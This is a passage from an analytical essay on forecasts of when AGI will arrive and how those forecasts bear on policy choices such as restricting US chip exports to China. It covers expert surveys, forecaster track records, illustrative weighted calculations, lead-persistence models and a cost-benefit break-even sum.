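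A more recent survey produced very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Its definition of AGI was close to "most intellectual work at the level of a skilled person". About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. The sample is too small to compare with a survey of 1,580 people, but the answers are almost two years newer.

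### Why the sceptics expect to wait longer

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He argues that a system must know how the physical world behaves in order to plan, and that predicting text does not teach it this. This is a serious objection to the idea that a language model could run a household or a building site. The objection is weaker if AGI is defined to include only intellectual work, although many office jobs also require understanding how things work outside the office.

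Gary Marcus, who disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, has long argued that neural networks fail when a situation differs too much from their training data. He wants developers to combine them with explicit rules and logic. Models that write programs and check proofs in Lean already combine the two to some extent, so AGI could be near even if he is right about the limits of neural networks.

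Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He thinks today's agents can't keep learning on the job as an employee does, and that fixing this and their other weaknesses will take years. He compares them to self-driving cars, where going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much work as reaching 90%, and so did each further step.

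The philosopher Toby Ord wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He reasons that reinforcement learning takes more compute per lesson as tasks get longer, because a model may work for hours and learn little more than whether it succeeded. Benjamin Todd in effect replies, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), that reinforcement learning and the other main sources of progress have all kept working so far. But Ord's forecast is about 2027 and later, so progress up to October 2026 can't refute it.

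Hassabis's list of what is missing overlaps a good deal with Karpathy's. Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 Hassabis named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. The two seem to disagree mostly about how long the solutions will take, and neither has a tested way to predict that.

The Cybernews survey suggests that many researchers think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and also think it is near. About 52% said it needs one, and 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. Some may have answered carelessly, but the two answers are consistent if the respondent expects the breakthrough soon. A sceptic must therefore show both that current methods are insufficient and that nobody will improve them in time.

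### How to make the dates comparable

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI builds its successor alone | 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 | None stated |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | None stated |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Summer 2026 | Fastest feasible progress |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | July 2026 | None |
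| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Every task | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | No major disruption to science |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | April to May 2026 | AGI comes before 2100 |

Some forecasts are too vague to go in the table. Nathan Benaich, an investor, ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will be able to score this prediction because it doesn't define AGI, although Benaich is one of the few forecasters who check their own work. He judged that two of his ten predictions from the previous year were right, five partly right and three wrong.

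The last row needs the most adjustment because its median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert on the institute's panel puts the chance of that at 80%, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation with the panel's other dates gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with proven records of forecasting world events, also said 80%, but their conditional median was 2047, which gives a 40% chance by that year.

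These are approximations because medians do not multiply exactly. Imagine a panel of three:

| Forecaster | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, and their product matches the median forecaster's 40%. If B and C swapped their answers to the second question, those medians would stay the same, but the products would be 76%, 16% and 15%, so the median forecast would fall to 16%. Multiplying the medians works well when people who think AGI is likely also expect it early. That pattern seems plausible, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

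The institute's question also asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises questions put to the same panel that ask what panelists will say instead of what will happen. A commenter defends the general method, arguing that people are often more candid about what others think than about their own opinions. Either way, the wording probably makes the forecast date a little later.

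Converting a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another is harder. Halstead's 60% by January 2030 is for an automated coder, which could be poor at law, so it overstates his chance of AGI by then. He is very unsure how long it would take to get from an automated coder to an AI as good as top experts at virtually everything. Some of his simulations limit the gap to two, five or ten years, and others set no limit. Conversely, the institute's panel would presumably give an earlier date for AI that does most intellectual work than for AI that has mastered every occupation. The two dates in the latest AI Impacts survey are still 56 years apart, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain why.

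The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier than an unconditional forecast would give, because its forecasters assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If there is a one-in-four chance that governments or companies will delay the automated coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60% falls to 45% (60% × 0.75). The one-in-four figure is invented, but OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 are a good reason not to use zero. The AI Impacts survey has a weaker condition. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume only that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

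It is safer to give the December 2024 survey less weight because of its age than to estimate a newer date by continuing its trend. The date for every task moved from 2059 to 2047 and then to 2042 in successive surveys, but more than two thirds of that change came in one jump between 2022 and 2023. The dates also depend partly on the method of analysis. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's few answers and averages the curves, and Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

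### How well these forecasters have done

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would reach given results on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. In December 2024, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not finished checking the result. Marcus had dismissed a forecast of this kind as "pure fantasy".

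The institute's panel still seemed to be making this mistake in spring 2026. It forecast when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The horizon at the start was an hour and a half, and at one doubling every four months it would reach eight hours in about ten months, in early 2027. The median expert said 2030, which implies a doubling time of about a year and a half, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was somewhat less than Naam's 4 hours, but close to the 3.4 hours the experts expected at the end of the year.

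This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't determine how much earlier. A panelist who corrected her forecast for software tasks might still think that the last few occupations will take decades to automate.

Predicting test scores well does not make someone a better guide to AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most tests. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Those who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Forecasters who agree about next year's scores can also disagree about what those scores mean for real work, and the survey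 did little to test their views on this.

The same people's revenue forecasts were far too low. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Todd found the same pattern in 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by December, but they passed $100 billion in July. He also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

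Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce. Geoffrey Hinton, an academic who worked part-time at Google, expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021. These five predictions were chosen because they were bold, so they are a poor sample of anyone's accuracy. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

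That adjustment fits Amodei's prediction about code fairly well, at least inside Anthropic, where Claude's share of the code was just over 80% in May 2026. It fails badly for radiologists, whose numbers have grown. Forecasters seem to underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how soon it will take over whole jobs. Forecasting AGI is more like forecasting the takeover of jobs, so the experts' poor record of predicting AI's progress in mathematics is not enough reason to adopt the laboratories' dates.

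The AI Futures Project has one of the better records for a detailed scenario. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a rapid path to superintelligence. The project estimates that events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, though it chose the measures and did the scoring itself. It also admits some clear misses, such as predicting that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a similar coding milestone was 2030, while their model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

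Metaculus forecasters moved their dates much earlier in the early 2020s, then partly reversed. Their median for the harder milestone was around 2031 at the end of 2024, but by July 2026 it was more than a year later, even though models had beaten most expectations in the meantime. Forecasters may have overreacted earlier, or may have thought harder about the milestone's requirement that a system assemble a model car. The reversal is a reason not to assume that each new, earlier date is more accurate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none is reliable enough to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

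### Who gains from near and distant dates

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that claims about imminent AGI help companies raise money and win support from governments. Investors who believe that the first company to reach AGI will dominate everything after it will tolerate years of losses. Hassabis has acknowledged a different motive, saying he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously. AI Now also points to a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

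*AGI Hype* also argues that if officials concentrate on AGI and it never comes, companies would get the result that suits them best, which is to sell ordinary AI under loose rules on copyright, transparency and market power. A reader objects that companies' incentives don't change the probability of AGI, and that a policy designed for a world without it could be a serious mistake if it is close. The author replies that officials should weigh research from across the field instead of taking Altman's word for it. The objection and the reply are compatible, and both seem right.

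People can gain from dismissing AGI too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models, and Marcus is known mainly for criticising them. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China benefits if officials believe AGI is distant, because that removes one reason for export controls. A software firm that wants to avoid new safety rules benefits from the same belief. A claim can also help a company in one way and hurt it in another. Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived might help Nvidia sell chips at home but strengthen the case against selling them abroad.

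A forecaster can deal with this bias by giving little weight to dates offered without an argument by anyone with a stake in the answer, and by judging the arguments such people do make on the evidence. Ignoring them altogether would not remove the bias. Superforecasters have less to gain than either side, but their forecasts about the Olympiad were less accurate than the experts'.

### An illustrative calculation

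One way to combine such different opinions is to describe two views, give each a weight, and average them. All the inputs below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose one view, close to that of the laboratories and the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 60%. The other, closer to the sceptics and the expert panel, puts it at 10%. A reader who gives the early view a weight of 40% and the late view 60% gets:

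0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 24% + 6% = 30%

| Weight on the early view | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% |

Each additional ten points of weight on the early view raises the result by five points. Two people who disagree strongly about whom to trust, and give that view weights of 20% and 60%, would get results of 20% and 40%. The result also depends on the probability each view assigns. If the early view's probability were only 45%, perhaps because of deliberate slowdowns, the result would be 24%. If the late view's were 20%, because the panel's past forecasts of progress were too slow, the result would be 36%.

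A single year is not enough for most decisions, so the same weights can be applied to several dates:

| By the end of | Early view | Late view | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 2% | 13% |
| 2030 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 2035 | 80% | 25% | 47% |
| 2040 | 85% | 35% | 55% |
| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 66% |

The combined median is around 2037, which is not an especially likely date under either view. Quoting only the median would hide a substantial chance of AGI within four years and a one-in-three chance that it arrives after 2050.

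For comparison, the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between the first two gives about 36% by 2030. This is close to 30% but doesn't confirm that estimate, since different invented weights would have produced a different result. His main reason for expecting such AI sooner is recursive self-improvement, and his reasons for expecting it later include a shortage of compute from about 2028 and the possibility that AI can't learn continuously.

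New evidence should change the weights only if the two views gave it different probabilities. Suppose the early view gives an 80% chance that by the end of 2027 AI can complete most freelance projects that take people several days, and the late view gives 40%. If AI can do this by then, the odds on the early view double, from 40:60 to 80:60. Its weight rises to 57%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises to about 39%. If it can't, the odds fall to a third of their original value, the weight drops to 18%, and the chance falls to about 19%. Another record on a mathematics test would hardly change the weights, because both views now predict it.

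## Moving from an arrival date to a policy choice

Combining the forecasts gives an illustrative 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, but a government can't decide from that figure alone whether to restrict chip sales, pay for data centres or do nothing. Two ministers could accept the figure and disagree about policy. One thinks rivals would copy the first AGI within months, so she wants to spend on cyber defences and on helping firms use AI. The other thinks the first country to build AGI would improve it faster than anyone could follow, so he wants to deny rivals the chips. They would still disagree if the figure rose to 90%. A third minister, who doesn't expect AGI before 2045, might support the same restriction because today's chips already help a rival's armed forces.

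An arrival date is more useful for ruling policies out than for choosing them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant. A plant begun in January 2027 could not open before the middle of 2029, so it would not affect who led if AGI arrived in 2028.

### Three questions and eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. In an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that most disputes about AI strategy come from unstated assumptions about three questions:

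- Will progress lead to superintelligence, or will it plateau for a long time? On a plateau, AI might be superb at mathematics and code but still struggle with judgement and some physical work.
- Will catching up be easy or hard? It is easy if rivals can steal a model's parameters, train well on older chips, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. It is hard if frontier models depend on hardware, data and experienced staff that rivals can't reproduce.
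- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate American breakthroughs later?

Two answers to each question give eight combinations.

| Progress | Catching up | China | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that no one else is close to |
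| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep pace while building defences |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide whether to hold back or use a brief lead |
| Plateau | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and speed up adoption |
| Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Make AI safe and share its benefits widely |
| Plateau | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones |
| Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Make allied systems the world's usual choice |

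The most drastic policies belong to the first row. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that Washington might need a new Manhattan Project, with emergency powers over industry, and would have to choose between one central laboratory and several competing ones. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and guard models and data centres against theft and sabotage. It might also seek an agreement with Beijing to slow down, because both countries would fear losing control of the technology. If China were not racing, the United States could slow down on its own and share access selectively with allies. But China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence.

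If rivals could copy superintelligence easily, being first would give little protection. Washington would need strong defences against cyber and biological attacks, and many AI companies would fail as others copied their products. Export controls would be almost useless if copying were easy because China had good chips of its own, but they could still delay China if it relied on theft or distillation. If China were not racing, there would be a better case for holding back, since an American breakthrough would give others something to copy, but this would be risky because China might be racing in secret.

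If AI progress plateaus, governments have more time. If catching up is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman favour research funding below emergency levels, long-term support for robotics and manufacturing, and export controls that don't stop American firms from selling AI abroad. If China isn't racing, the United States can concentrate on safety, medicine and education. If catching up is easy, they want Washington to finance American data centres and networks overseas and to license safe models widely or publish them. Export controls would achieve little in that case and might slow the spread of American systems. If catching up is easy and China isn't racing, the contest would resemble the one over 5G mobile networks, where deployment and scale decided the outcome.

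A forecast of AGI does not settle the first of these questions, which is about superintelligence, because AI could match skilled people at most intellectual work and then stall. Sullivan and Feldman would presumably count that as a plateau, though AI at that level would be far more disruptive than the uneven systems they describe.

### How much is known about the answers

The capability measurements show no plateau up to autumn 2026, but steady progress so far does not establish that superintelligence is within reach. Evidence on the other questions is thinner. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan put the American lead over China at about six months in October. If time horizons double every four months, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. That advantage is useful, but its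 current size does not show whether it could last.

Experts disagree sharply about how widely the ability to build frontier AI models will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy specialists between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected only two or three actors to have this ability in 2035, while 54% expected dozens to have it. Just 10% gave answers near the middle of the scale, so a government that prepared for the average answer would be preparing for a world that few of these experts expect. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Only 39% of all respondents rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of what will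 happen.

China's intentions are hard to read too. In Kelly and Feng's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S.* (2026), an interview on American public radio, the correspondent Emily Feng says it is clear from Chinese planning documents that China aims to develop and apply AI as fast as possible, but she doubts this means it wants to be first to build the most dangerous models. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China's spy chief publicly warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. A government with that fear might hold back, or race to ensure that any such system was its own.

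### Planning for several futures

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and check whether each major policy makes sense in it. Officials should then ask how to avoid the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. Policies that work in several worlds, or that a government can easily reverse, are safer than ones that would do serious damage if the base case proved wrong. Officials should also have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and intelligence agencies should watch how quickly rivals copy new capabilities and where China is investing.

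Suppose, for illustration, that officials put the chance of superintelligence within their planning period at 20%, the chance that catching up is hard at 40%, and the chance that China is racing at 60%. If the three are independent, the most likely world is one where AI plateaus, catching up is easy and China is racing, at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%. The chance that superintelligence arrives, catching up is hard and China is racing is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 5%.

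They probably aren't independent, though, because China would be more likely to race if superintelligence seemed close. If the chance of a race in that case is 90%, the 5% rises to about 7%.

Publishing powerful models might be sensible in the base case, but in the more dangerous case it could give away the whole lead, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Licensing models to companies in allied countries would spread American systems more slowly, but the government could tighten the terms later. Licensing is therefore the better hedge unless faster spread is worth a great deal. Even the base case has a 71% chance of being wrong here, which is reason enough not to plan for it alone.

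Policy can also change the answers. Sullivan and Feldman note that tighter export controls make catching up harder, and that China's decision to race depends partly on how hard it thinks catching up will be. Tighter controls might therefore slow China's progress and persuade it to invest more.

The framework's main weakness is that almost any policy makes sense in at least one of its eight worlds. Someone who wants a new Manhattan Project can point to the arms race, and someone who wants unrestricted exports can point to the plateau. To choose between policies, officials need to estimate how likely each world is and what is at stake in it. The choice also depends heavily on whether an early lead can last.

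### When an early lead could become permanent

Technological leads have usually faded. Britain lost its near-monopoly on industrial machinery, and other countries caught up with American chipmakers. Sytsma asks what would have to be different for a lead in AGI to last. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an initial lead that compounds until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance within a useful time. The definition covers only economics, not whether the leader could win a war or would try to dominate anyone.

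His model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks how far apart they are in three dimensions: the quality of their AI, how much of it their economies use, and how much hardware they have to run it. When hardware is plentiful, the first two determine whether the lead lasts. In simpler symbols than Sytsma's, and after any initial head start has ended:

dx/dt = m·z − f·x

dz/dt = n·x − g·z

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in adoption, both as logarithms, so zero means the two sides are level. The values f and g are the rates at which the gaps would fade by themselves as the follower imitates the leader. The value m measures how much the leader's AI improves because more people use it, and n measures how much better AI increases adoption. If both gaps tend to fade, the lead becomes permanent when:

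m × n > f × g

Suppose each gap would fade by about a fifth a year, so f and g are both 0.2 and their product is 0.04. If m and n are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. Sytsma calls the second case a development flywheel. It doesn't require recursive self-improvement, because the leader's AI improves through experience with customers.

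If recursive self-improvement is strong enough, the quality gap widens by itself, which makes f negative. The lead then grows regardless of the other values.

A shortage of hardware limits how much AI each side can use, but it can also protect the leader. If the leader is richer, it can buy more hardware, run more AI, learn more from that use and become richer still. With quick investment, this loop makes a lead permanent when:

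m × k > f × (j − k)

The value j is the rate at which a hardware lead would fade, and k measures how strongly higher income increases investment in hardware. In Sytsma's model, k ranges from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. If f and j are both 0.2 and k is 0.1, the loop requires m to be above 0.2. At 2.4% of GDP, roughly what four American companies planned to spend in 2026, m would have to be almost 1.5, which is above Sytsma's maximum of 1. But if leads faded half as fast, an m of about 0.3 would be enough. Nobody has measured m, so we can't use the model to determine which case applies.

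Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values. In about a fifth of them, the lead faded. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, and 96% of those cases involved self-improving technology. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so a lead can be permanent in the model's sense without being overwhelming.

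These shares depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for f, so they can't be treated as probabilities. He drew f evenly from between −0.5 and 0.3. About 62% of that range is negative, so at least that proportion of runs was bound to produce a growing lead. The hundredfold gap also looks extreme beside the 3.7-fold average gain from AI agents in his earlier model. Sytsma presents the simulations as a way to find the conditions for a lasting lead, and they are much more convincing for that purpose than as a forecast.

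He also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. A strong package that slowed the leader's research and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving technology, but in only 12% of the cases with it. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs. These tests concern a follower trying to hold back a leader, so they don't directly show whether American controls could hold back China.

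Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this better when the technology improves itself. When it doesn't, strengthening the policy package with the same starting point raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. Still, governments that wait until a permanent lead is obvious will probably have missed the best time to prevent one. He recommends watching how fast AI use is growing, how much of the income goes back into hardware, and how much models learn from use, none of which a test score shows.

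### Whether capabilities leak too quickly

One objection to restrictions is that rivals copy new capabilities too fast for any lead to last. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese competitors were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that Chinese companies can rent the best American chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia.

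*The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, disputes that the gap is closing. It says the American lead had been widening and cites a Reuters report that tougher controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks. That evidence is second-hand, and a few weeks is a short time to see an effect.

Even if copying continues, the lead could grow. Suppose China always reproduces an American model after six months. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the American models can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the same delay would let them complete tasks eight times as long. The objection therefore holds only if copying speeds up along with research. It might, since the follower would also have AI researchers, who would know what the leader had shown to be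 possible.

Distillation also requires access to the stronger model's answers. A laboratory that used its best models only for its own research would give rivals less to imitate, although spies could still steal the parameters. So past copying of publicly available chatbots is only moderate evidence about how quickly anyone could copy a superhuman AI researcher.

Another objection is Narayanan's view that using AI well matters more than inventing it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as developing it. He warns that self-improving AI could instead leave them permanently unable to catch up with the leaders.

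Sytsma's model allows for both possibilities because it includes a separate gap for adoption. In a summary of the report for a general audience, he writes that China could gain an advantage without the best models because it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. American controls might then preserve a lead in research while China gained the larger economic benefit. But running AI for a whole economy takes many chips, so controls could slow a rival's adoption as well as its research. They could also cause American companies to lose foreign customers. NDTV reports that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington hurried to make a counter-offer.

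### A break-even sum

A simple sum can show how much these disagreements matter. A restriction pays for itself if:

p × q × d × V > C

- p is the chance that AGI arrives while the restriction is working.
- q is the chance that a lead at that point lasts.
- d is how much the restriction adds to the country's chance of keeping the lead.
- V is the value of keeping it.
- C is the cost of the restriction.

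Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is $50 billion, V is $5 trillion and d is 0.1, so the restriction raises the chance of keeping the lead by ten percentage points. If q is 0.5, then q × d × V is $250 billion, and p must exceed 50/250, or 20%. If q is 0.25, the product falls to $125 billion and p must exceed 40%.

With the illustrative p of 30%, the expected benefit is $75 billion in the first case and $37.5 billion in the second. The restriction is worth its cost only in the first case, though the forecast of AGI is the same in both. The two ministers at the start of this section could disagree in this way.

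The value of p has to be the chance that AGI arrives while the restriction works, so the table takes p from the combined forecast for three dates.

| Restriction works until the end of | p | Expected benefit if q is 0.5 | Expected benefit if q is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 13% | $32.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2030 | 30% | $75 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 2035 | 47% | $117.5 billion | $58.8 billion |

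A restriction that costs $50 billion loses money in both cases if rivals can get around it by 2028, and makes money in both if it lasts until 2035. But a longer restriction would usually cost more, because the country would lose sales for more years and its rivals would have more time to replace its products.

If the reason for the restriction is that self-improving AI could make a lead permanent, p should be the chance of a superhuman AI researcher rather than the chance of AGI, and that chance might be higher or lower. p also includes cases where AGI arrives a month after the restriction begins, when the restriction would have had almost no time to slow anyone down.

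Because the inputs multiply, halving any of the others doubles the p required. A government that is confident about p but is guessing at d would therefore gain little from a better forecast of AGI. With p at 30%, d must exceed 13% if q is 0.25, but only about 7% if q is 0.5. In either case, evidence about how far controls delay a rival could settle the choice.

### Costs and benefits missing from the sum

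C also has to include the expected cost of retaliation, which the $50 billion leaves out. China supplies many components for American data centres, as well as rare earths, metals used in products such as guided missiles. In 2025 it agreed to keep supplying rare earths in return for lower tariffs. If a restriction has a 20% chance of provoking retaliation that costs $200 billion, that adds $40 billion to C. The required p then rises from 20% to 36% if q is 0.5, or from 40% to 72% if q is 0.25. A p of 30% would be too low to justify the restriction in either case.

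War could matter even more. A country that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent lead has a reason to attack or sabotage the rival's data centres first. An extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that costs $50 trillion adds $50 billion in expected costs, which would double C. A restriction could also make war less likely by weakening a hostile country's armed forces. No one can estimate these changes in probability well enough to put them in a budget, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero.

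A country might gain more from cooperating than from a lead in AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If they play once, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has a reason to sabotage its rival whatever the rival does, so both end up worse off. Countries that deal with each other for years can reward cooperation and punish cheating, which makes an agreement more feasible. But they must be able to detect cheating, and the Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that senior American officials doubted anyone could verify an AI agreement. A restriction could make an agreement harder by increasing distrust, or easier by giving Washington something to offer.

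The sum also assigns no benefit to the restriction if AGI never arrives. Sullivan and Feldman think export controls would still be useful if AI progress reached a plateau and catching up were hard, because frontier models would remain important for security. Someone who supports a restriction mainly for military reasons should count the security benefit separately, since it could justify the policy even if p were close to zero.

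The value of keeping the lead is probably the hardest input to estimate. The $5 trillion is about one sixth of a year's American GDP. If V were $1 trillion, the restriction would not be worth its cost even if AGI were certain and q were 0.5. If V were $50 trillion, a p of 2% would be enough. Sytsma's models don't narrow this range much, because his results depend on how completely AI replaces workers and how quickly the other country catches up. He also assumes that people can control the AI. If racing to keep a lead made a disaster more likely, V could be much smaller than the economic gains, or negative.

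Timing also changes V. A $5 trillion gain that arrives in 20 years is worth about $2.8 trillion today at a 3% discount rate. Using that value raises the required p from 20% to 36% when q is 0.5.

A government can avoid choosing a single V by calculating how large V would have to be to justify a restriction. With p at 30%, d at 0.1 and C at $50 billion, V must exceed $3.3 trillion if q is 0.5, or $6.7 trillion if q is 0.25. Adding the $40 billion for expected retaliation raises those figures to $6 trillion and $12 trillion. Officials who support the restriction can then explain why they think the lead is worth that much, and to whom.

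## Deciding whether to restrict chip sales to China

The restriction governments argue about most is the American control on AI chip sales to China. Washington introduced it in 2022, tightened it in 2023, planned a worldwide version in January 2025, loosened the China control that December, and tightened part of it again in November 2026. Officials' beliefs about AI also changed over this period, but in less clear steps than the rules did.

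The case for withholding the newest chips from China is much stronger if self-improving AI is near, but how near it is does not by itself settle whether to restrict sales.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What changed | Belief about AI behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The most advanced AI chips need an export licence for China | More compute leads predictably to better AI |
| October 2023 | The controls also cover modified chips made for China, and buyers elsewhere with Chinese headquarters | Superintelligence may be only a few years away |
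| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule plans worldwide licensing, with countries in tiers | The same |
| December 2025 | Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 chip, under conditions | Spreading American technology is worth more than withholding older chips |
| November 2026 | Large amounts of compute rented to Chinese companies need a licence | Access to advanced chips can threaten national security wherever the chips are |

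The beliefs in the first three rows come from Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank. It cites Chris Miller, who wrote a book on the chip industry and says the 2022 controls came about because the National Security Council concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Officials had scaling laws in mind. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and Brookings argues that the talk of superintelligence that followed prompted the 2023 update and the Diffusion Rule.

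This account of officials' motives is a reconstruction, and it may overstate how much superintelligence mattered to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the aim since 2022 as keeping Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. Someone could support that aim without expecting superintelligence.

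The Diffusion Rule hardly took effect. The Biden administration issued it in its last days. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

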